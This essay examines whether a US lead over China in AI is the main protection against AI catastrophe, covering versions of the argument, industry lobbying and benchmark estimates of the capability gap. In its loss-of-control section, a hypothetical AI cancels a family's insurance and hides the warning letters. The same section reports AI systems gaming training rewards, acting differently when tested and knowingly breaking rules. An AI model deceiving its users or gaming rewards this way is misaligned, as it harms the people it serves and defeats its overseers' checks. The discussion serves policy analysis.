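# The argument that a US victory in the AI race with China is the main safeguard against AI catastrophe

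## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

The leadership argument is the claim that US or democratic leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) is itself the main protection against AI catastrophe. Its proponents reason that AI will soon be powerful enough to shift the balance of power between countries, and that China is the only serious rival to the United States in building it. They conclude that the world is safest if the United States, alone or with other democracies, builds the strongest systems first and stays ahead.

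Technology executives, investors and US officials all make some version of this argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, states the conclusion: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from policies that hold them back, which is a reason to check the paper's premises but does not make them false.

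Two separate reasons support the conclusion. The first is about who holds the strongest systems. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that elected governments should carry that responsibility. The second is about time. If Chinese developers are close behind, American firms feel pressure to release new models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A wide lead would ease that pressure. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, gives this second reason in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, where he argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety. The two reasons need separate evidence, because a country could hold the strongest systems without ever using its lead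 to improve safety.

### The basic terms

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and "the frontier" also refers to the firms that build them. A lead is how far one country's or firm's best models are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. In May 2026, Anthropic put the US lead over China at several months or more, and it wants policies that would extend the lead to between one and two years.

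Compute means the chips and processing capacity that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. For more than a decade, models have grown more capable as developers used more compute. A firm with spare chips can also run more experiments, and so find better training methods sooner. Companies in the United States and allied countries design and make the most advanced chips, so Washington can restrict China's access to them. Export controls are US and allied limits on selling those chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Because the controls apply to sales, they do not stop a Chinese firm from renting time on the same chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. According to Anthropic, a bill to close this gap passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 but had not passed the Senate by May.

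An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American firms to collect such outputs on a large scale. Both practices affect how much a lead is worth, because distillation lets a rival catch up without doing the original research, and open-weight release gives a capability to people whom neither government controls.

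Much of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI systems help to design the next generation, which is better at the same work, and the cycle repeats faster each time. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and some doubt that it will happen. If it does, a head start of a few months, which might otherwise stay that small, could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

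Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to trade safety for speed because each fears losing. Pacing is the policy of slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

### Five catastrophes that "safety" can cover

The claim that an American lead keeps the world safe may refer to any of five catastrophes: misuse by a rival state, misuse by criminals or terrorists, abuse of power by the winner, war between the powers, or loss of control over AI. These catastrophes have different causes, and a lead could prevent one while having no effect on another or making it worse.

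Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI system to do it. The leadership argument is most concrete about misuse by a rival state. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach, and Anthropic expects powerful AI to remove that limit. Such a government could also use AI to attack other countries' computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure before anyone else had the tool.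 In this case, a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems.

Criminals and terrorists need only access to a model, and an American model that someone has stolen or released openly would serve them as well as a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry AI could favour attackers over defenders, for instance by helping a state or a private group invent new biological weapons. China is relevant to this risk mainly because its developers have often released the weights of models with dangerous uses, though Anthropic adds that they now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

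Picturing the contest as democracies against dictators obscures the risk that the winner will abuse its power. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "internal dictators". Anthropic fears that AI could allow a ruler in China to do without human enforcers. The same mechanism would work just as well for a president, a general or the head of an AI company in a country that was a democracy when it took the lead.

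War could start without anyone losing control of an AI system. AI capability is harder to measure than a stock of missiles or planes, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger. A government that believes the other is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a motive to strike first, and Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars for this reason. They also give reasons why this might not happen. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Still, a wide and growing lead could help cause this kind of catastrophe.

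Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. The usual explanation of how this could happen is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

A household example shows how misalignment differs from misuse. Suppose a family lets an AI system manage its accounts. If a thief learns the password and tells the system to send him the family's savings, and it does, that is misuse, because the system followed a criminal's instruction. It would be misalignment if the family told the system to keep monthly spending as low as possible, and it cancelled the home insurance and hid the insurer's warning letters. A better password would have stopped the thief, but neither it nor the family's good intentions would have kept the system from cancelling the insurance.

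A national lead affects who gives AI systems their orders, but it reduces misalignment only if the leading country uses its extra time to build systems that reliably do what their developers intend. Alignment alone isn't enough for safety either, because a system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned from the dictator's point of view, and everyone else is still in danger.

Developers can't simply specify what they want, according to Rendall and colleagues, because a central training method rewards a system for behaviour that stands in for the real aim, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals, since many goals would produce the same behaviour. Frontier systems can also frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently. Harm does not require malice. In an example the paper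 takes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, an engineer with nothing against ants floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. The likelihood of such an outcome from AI is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

### AI in late 2026

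These questions have become pressing because AI is advancing quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in the same period, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had worked out with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it within a day, although no human yet fully understands it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10%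 chance that anyone would solve another problem of this rank by the end of the year. It also cautions that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Rendall and colleagues, citing reports on a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents, see evidence that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Washington and Beijing have begun to respond with a formal dialogue on superintelligence, which covers model testing and human oversight, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insists in Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* that cooperation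 must coexist with strategic competition.

### The questions to answer

The leadership argument combines claims about technology, China and American politics, and some of them could be true while others are false. Judging it requires answering seven questions, best taken in this order.

1. Which version is the speaker making? "The United States must win" and "democracies together must not fall behind" call for different evidence. So do the claims that a lead is enough for safety and that it merely helps.

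2. Is there a race, what would count as winning it, and how large is the lead? Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks on which capabilities it must lead, by how much and for how long. Anthropic itself thinks the word "race" misleads, because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

3. How far would an American lead prevent misuse by China, and by criminals and terrorists? A government that is some months behind still has powerful AI.

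4. Would it prevent loss of control? Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength.

5. Would the leading firms and their government spend the lead on safety, or on extending the lead?

6. What danger does the effort to win add? This covers corners cut under race dynamics, China's reaction to the prospect of an overwhelming American advantage, and the power that victory would place in a few hands at home.

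7. How does winning compare with other safeguards, such as domestic regulation, joint research on safety, or an agreement on pacing that each side can verify? The leadership argument makes a lead the *main* protection. A lead could do some good and still fall short of that, if another measure would do more or if the lead protects only in combination with it.

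## Establish which version of the argument is being made

There are four different arguments for wanting the United States to win the AI race. Some people hold that a Chinese victory is the greatest danger AI poses. Others expect that the leading country will write the rules for everyone else, that it will use its lead for safety work, or that an open society will notice its mistakes sooner than a closed one would. Many speakers combine these arguments, but it helps to separate them because each depends on premises the others don't need, and a fact that refutes one may not refute the rest.

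### China's victory is the greatest danger

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a blunt version of this argument in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would spread its AI wherever it powers 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or supplies consumer apps such as TikTok. In a passage reproduced by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He proposed pursuing AI with "maximum force and speed".

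Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, took the same position in January 2025, when he was chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A code in the advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy. Trump's own version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues take from a New York Times report of 14 September 2026.

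Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems will not turn on people of their own accord, so the danger lies in who commands them.
2. China's rulers would use dominance in AI to control people at home and to extend that control abroad.
3. If the United States and its allies dominate AI, China cannot.
4. Every other danger from AI is smaller, or ordinary measures can deal with it.

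Conclusion: an American victory removes the greatest danger and is therefore the main safeguard.

Most speakers talk only about China's intentions and leave out the claims that AI is harmless in itself and that its other dangers are minor. Andreessen made both claims openly. He wrote that AI has no goals, is not alive, and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill anyone. He dismissed four of the five risks that people most often raise, including mass unemployment and human extinction, and accepted only that AI will help bad people do bad things. Alan Jacobs, who published a copy of Andreessen's essay with critical notes, also sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that Andreessen called the people who worry about it a cult instead of arguing the point.

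Someone who thinks loss of control is a real possibility can accept everything Andreessen says about Beijing and still deny that a US victory makes the world safe. Wang seems to have changed his position, since his November 2026 warning about self-improving AI concerns a danger that beating China does not remove.

American dominance in AI also wouldn't necessarily make China weak. Andreessen says China sees AI as a tool for controlling its own population. A government can do that with AI that is good enough for the task, even if another country's AI is better.

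### Whoever leads sets the rules

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented the future of AI in The Washington Post in July 2024 as a choice between a democratic vision and an authoritarian one. In February 2025, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google executive James Manyika wrote in a company post that democracies should lead in AI development. The Trump administration wrote in the first line of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by Transformer, that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* that the leading systems must "encode our values, grow our economy, and advance national security".

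Behind these statements lies an argument of this kind:

1. The world will adopt the standards of the country whose AI it uses, and that country's models will carry its makers' values.
2. American or democratic rules and values are better than those of the Chinese Communist Party.
3. Those rules and values would prevent the catastrophes that people fear from AI.

Conclusion: the world is safest if the United States, or democracies together, lead.

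Few people in Washington dispute that democratic rules are better. The claim that they would prevent a catastrophe needs more support than it gets, because setting the rules makes people safer only if some of those rules are about safety. According to Transformer, the Action Plan, for example, calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging states from regulating AI and having the government, above all the Pentagon, buy more of it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The United States could meet that definition by selling chips and models around the world without requiring any safety tests.

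The phrase "our values" also needs scrutiny. Zuckerberg wants American systems to spread democratic values but rejects the idea that a company should build one set of values into its models. He argues that an agent should share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He reconciles these positions by treating individual empowerment as the value that spreads. But a model that serves whatever goals its user has would spread few of its maker's other values abroad, and it would serve an authoritarian government official as readily as an American user unless the legal and safety limits prevented it.

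These speakers also disagree about who should lead. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should. The Action Plan calls for dominance by the United States alone, and Trump says that the country is leading "China, and all others", which includes its allies. Evidence that European or Japanese rules would be good supports leadership by democracies, but not dominance by the United States. The dominance language also has a drawback. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

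Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent combines two of the arguments in a post on X that Transformer quoted in the spring of 2026. He wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any country other than the United States "set the global standard". This is a claim about who sets the rules, but by calling it *the* real threat, Bessent also ranks it above every other danger, as Andreessen does. Good evidence about standards would support the claim about rules but not the ranking.

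### A lead buys time for safety

This argument starts from the opposite view of the technology, namely that AI may be dangerous whoever builds it.

1. Making advanced AI safe takes time, and developers who fear being overtaken will not take it.
2. A wide lead over China would ease that fear.
3. The leading firms and their government would spend the extra time on safety.
4. The time would be long enough for the work to succeed.

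Conclusion: a lead is the main safeguard, because it makes the safety work possible.

Anthropic and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner have made the fullest cases for this version. Whether anyone would use a lead this way is a separate question with its own evidence. This version is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's, because if AI cannot turn on its makers, there is far less to do with the extra months. A speaker who uses both arguments in one speech is relying on two incompatible accounts of what AI is.

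The argument also comes with a condition. Zuckerberg writes that if American labs extend their lead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions". Otherwise, he warns, delaying a release by even a month could lose the lead and make things worse. He also writes that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable. By his own description of the industry, then, a firm would seldom have a large enough lead to slow down.

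### Open societies correct their mistakes

Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, defended American leadership on this ground in 2025. Her argument depends only on Americans finding out sooner when something has gone wrong, not on their being wiser or better than anyone else.

1. Whoever builds the most advanced AI will make serious mistakes with it.
2. In an open society journalists, courts, legislators and independent researchers expose mistakes and force changes, while an authoritarian government can hide them.
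3. Outsiders can see enough of what AI developers do to notice the mistakes.
4. The mistakes leave time for correction.

Conclusion: it is safer for an open society to be at the frontier.

The argument is attractive, partly because it requires so little of the people in charge. It is hardest to defend when the catastrophe is loss of control, since a mistake that ended human control of AI might leave nobody able to correct it.

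Rice's version can also conflict with the others. In 2018 the US Senate questioned Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The hearing was an example of the kind of correction that, on Rice's argument, makes an American lead safe. According to Transformer, Zuckerberg told the senators that if Congress limited technologies like facial recognition, American firms would "fall behind Chinese competitors". He may have been right about the competition, but he was using the fear of losing to China to ward off that kind of correction. Anyone who relies on Rice's version should want strong courts, a curious press and legislatures free to act, and should worry when a plan for winning the race discourages states from regulating.

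### Amodei's entente plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined several of these arguments in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He described an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from the research institute RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Once ahead, the allies would share AI's economic benefits with authoritarian countries that turned to liberal democracy, while the rest would face a superior military enhanced by AI.

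The stick is a response to Andreessen's fear. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and the entente is meant to prevent that. The carrot is part of the rule-setting argument, because the leaders use access to their technology to spread their form of government. Restricting chips widens the gap, which is also necessary for the case for buying time.

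The plan combines arguments, so it depends on the premises of each and adds some of its own. The allies have to stay together even when one of them could earn a great deal by selling chips to China. Their lead has to last long enough for the offer to be worth accepting. Governments on the other side have to prefer the bargain to stealing the technology, or to attacking before they fall hopelessly behind militarily. The strategy's great attraction is that it has an end point, which Amodei describes as a settlement that other countries might choose to join. Trump's slogan leaves out what happens after the win.

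However, neither the carrot nor the stick affects how an AI system behaves. If the allies' own models were misaligned, the entente would spread them to every country that accepted the offer. A reader who believes that loss of control is the largest danger would need more from Amodei than the diplomatic strategy.

### Is winning enough, or does it only help?

All four arguments have stronger and weaker forms, and speakers often switch from one form to the other without saying so. The word "must" is especially easy to misunderstand. "America must lead" means that falling behind would be dangerous, but listeners easily take it to mean that leading would be enough for safety. Even if a US lead is necessary, a catastrophe could still happen for other reasons.

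| What the speaker claims | Typical wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning is enough | "Whoever wins AI, wins" | One catastrophe that could still happen after a US victory |
| Losing is the worst danger | "The single greatest risk", "the real threat" | Another danger that is at least as likely and as severe |
| Winning is necessary | "America must lead" | A realistic way to be safe without a US lead |
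| Winning helps | "A lead may give us time" | Proof that the effort to win does more harm than the lead does good |

Small changes in wording can move a claim from one row to another, so it helps to check the original. Transformer, for instance, quotes Andreessen as fearing that China wins "global dominance", which is a larger claim than the "global AI dominance" he wrote.

Zuckerberg's essay moves from a modest claim to a much stronger one. He first says that which nations lead in AI "will contribute to" a new balance of power. He then warns that any policy that delays American releases by even a month "could add significant risk" to American leadership. He concedes that a longer lead may sometimes allow safer solutions, but concludes that losing the lead is almost sure to be a bigger and more lasting threat to national security than any single problem AI brings. He reaches this conclusion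 without comparing falling behind with a biological attack or with losing control of AI.

Later in the same essay, Zuckerberg addresses the fear that AI itself will escape human control. He proposes to guard against this by spreading superintelligent agents so widely that they check one another, and he does not rely on American leadership at all. The most dangerous scenario, he writes, is a leading lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself, and that lab could well be American. So, on a careful reading, he does not believe that a US lead is the main safeguard against this catastrophe. His policy advice still depends on the stronger claim that it is, because a lead that merely helps would not justify treating a month's delay as a grave risk.

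The Biden administration is another example, having made one form of the argument in public and, reportedly, the other in private. In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, President Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI, and warned that AI could create new threats "unless safeguards are in place". He was claiming that US leadership is necessary, but that safeguards are too. Three days later the news site Axios published an account of private conversations with his senior officials. In the extract that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reprints, the officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but every move aimed to keep China from getting there first. "Nothing else matters, they basically said." The word "basically" shows that this is the reporters' paraphrase,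 which is weaker evidence than a quotation. If it is fair, though, the officials gave safeguards a much lower priority in private than Biden did in his speech.

Altman gave an example of ranking in May 2025, when he asked a Senate committee for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He supports regulation there only on that condition, which would rule out a safety test that caused a three-month delay, however useful the test was.

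When a speaker's wording doesn't show which version they mean, you can usually find out by asking what else would still be needed if the United States had a secure two-year lead tomorrow. A speaker who lists testing, regulation or talks with Beijing is making the weaker claim, and should be ready to say how much of the safety comes from the lead and how much from the other measures.

### Who gains from the argument

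Companies that stand to profit from the leadership argument have promoted it for years. *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces where technology companies and investors invoked a race with China and which policies they were asking for at the time. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which presents much of the evidence.

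On their account, the fear dates from 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used that fear. Zuckerberg's Senate testimony came the following year. Defence contractors cited China to argue for a larger military AI budget, and the Pentagon's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In this period Palantir, which supplies AI to militaries, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Sweeping export controls followed in October 2022.

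AI companies and investors then used the same story to oppose regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

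Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, describes how industry witnesses tied unrestricted development to American values and how a number of senators then made the same connection. The senators were not always arguing against regulation, however, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, spoke of the "American way of putting things in place" when discussing how to regulate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that Washington's policies on AI adoption, data centres and chip exports were in line with what companies were lobbying for.

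Research that traces who said what, and who benefited, can show that the race story was useful. Its main limit is that it cannot show what Washington would have done if nobody had lobbied, so "parallel" is the right word. The Chinese plan of 2017 was real and gave officials their own reason to pay attention. The story's usefulness also does not show whether a speaker is sincere, and the Transformer article allows that some are true believers with legitimate concerns.

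The companies also wanted different policies, so it is too simple to say that industry gets its way. Anthropic argues that beating China requires tight controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to lobby Trump personally to get him to drop a ban on sales of the H20 chip to China. Huang argued that the United States is better off if China depends on American designs. Both companies invoke American leadership, each in support of a policy that would help its own business.

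A speaker's stake in a claim does not make the claim false. Anthropic, which argues for export controls, and Nvidia, which argues against them, both have a stake in the outcome, but at most one of them can be wrong about whether the controls should exist. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy.

A speaker's stake in the outcome does affect how much weight their word deserves. Someone with a product to sell tends to choose evidence that helps, and ten executives who would all gain from the same policy are not ten independent witnesses, so their factual claims need checking against other sources. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was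 just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, a congressional commission recommended that the United States start its own Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI.

The critics should face the same scrutiny. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research institutes that helped to shape Biden's policy and has close links with Anthropic. This doesn't discredit the article, just as Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't discredit its position. But when Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", he is making a claim about what China is trying to build, which evidence about American lobbyists can't establish.

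## Check whether there is a race, what winning means and how large the lead is

People who talk about winning the AI race have at least four goals in mind: reaching AGI first and gaining a decisive strategic advantage, keeping American models ahead of China's, getting the world to use American technology, and having the stronger military. The United States could achieve some of these and fail at others, so anyone who says it must win should specify which goals they mean.

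### What counts as winning

The race has a definitive winner only if one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, because a country that can dominate every rival can also stop them from catching up. Building AGI first isn't enough. If China built AGI six months after the United States, both countries would have it, and the American head start would be decisive only if an intelligence explosion had already put US systems too far ahead for China to catch up.

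Keeping American models ahead of China's is a contest without an end. A lead this year doesn't guarantee one next year.

David Sacks's goal of a world that runs on American technology is about market share, and the results so far are mixed. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that American firms, which keep most of their models closed and sell them, earn far more from their models than Chinese firms do. But Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular open family, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on it. This contest has no definite end either, because customers can switch suppliers.

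Military superiority can also lapse, and it depends on more than model quality. An army that has put a year-old model into thousands of drones may be stronger than one whose government owns the best model but hasn't yet found a military use for it.

These goals can conflict. Selling advanced chips to Chinese firms spreads American technology, as Sacks wants, but it also helps those firms build better models.

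Unless it leads to a decisive strategic advantage, an American lead only delays what China can do. A rival that stays six months behind gets every new capability six months later. For a lead to be the main protection against catastrophe, the United States must either make good use of each delay or stay ahead until the danger has passed, and nobody knows when that will be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. She says none had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. Anthropic's target of a one-to-two-year lead is an exception.

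### How evaluators measure the lead

To measure a lead in months, evaluators test many models, find the American model that did about as well as the newest Chinese one, and count the time between the two releases.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in April 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that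 the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

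DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. Both results can be accurate, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two unpublished sets of problems. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

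Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and the makers of open-weight models seem to do this more. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks, estimates that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them poorly and make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek's model itself and checking that it could reproduce one of the company's published scores.

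CAISI isn't neutral. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes it as a key part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI publishes its methods, and testers with other interests have found similar lags.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons largely overlap because the best open models are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of general capability, ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This method favours open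 models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical re-runs of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months.

The gap in capability was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. That step took OpenAI more than eight months, so "four months behind" may understate the gap.

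*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures cyber skills separately. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best American models of four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show what either model could do against a well-protected company. In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

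CAISI tested GLM-5.2 too and put it about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Older and narrower estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to estimate a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models. Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months in a study of offensive cyber skills that The Decoder covered.

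### What changed after July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July persuaded some observers that the US had lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had beaten the best from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which produces what users see on a screen. The model also ranked third on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American firms released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

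Kimi K3 did much worse at attacking software. CAISI and AISI tested it together and found it far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warns that its estimate of the model's cyber ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than its other estimates. Still, a model's rank in front-end coding doesn't show how it ranks in dangerous capabilities.

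Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, performed unevenly even within cyber security. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives company figures showing that the model found software flaws slightly more often than Anthropic's Mythos 5 (84.5% against 83.8%) but scored much lower on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls.

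Two months earlier, GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April, scored 57% in the same evaluation. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. But if the comparison is roughly right, a Chinese company took about four months to match one of the most alarming skills of an American model that the public couldn't use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of research on the subject, reports a longer lag. It combines several cyber tests and in October put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

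| Evaluator and date | Models tested | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model each day | General | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
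| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

None of these evaluations supports the claim that China has drawn level, and none shows a lead of a year.

The gap may now be growing. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter American restrictions could extend the lag to nine months, which is longer than any evaluation in the table found. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly lowered Chinese scores.

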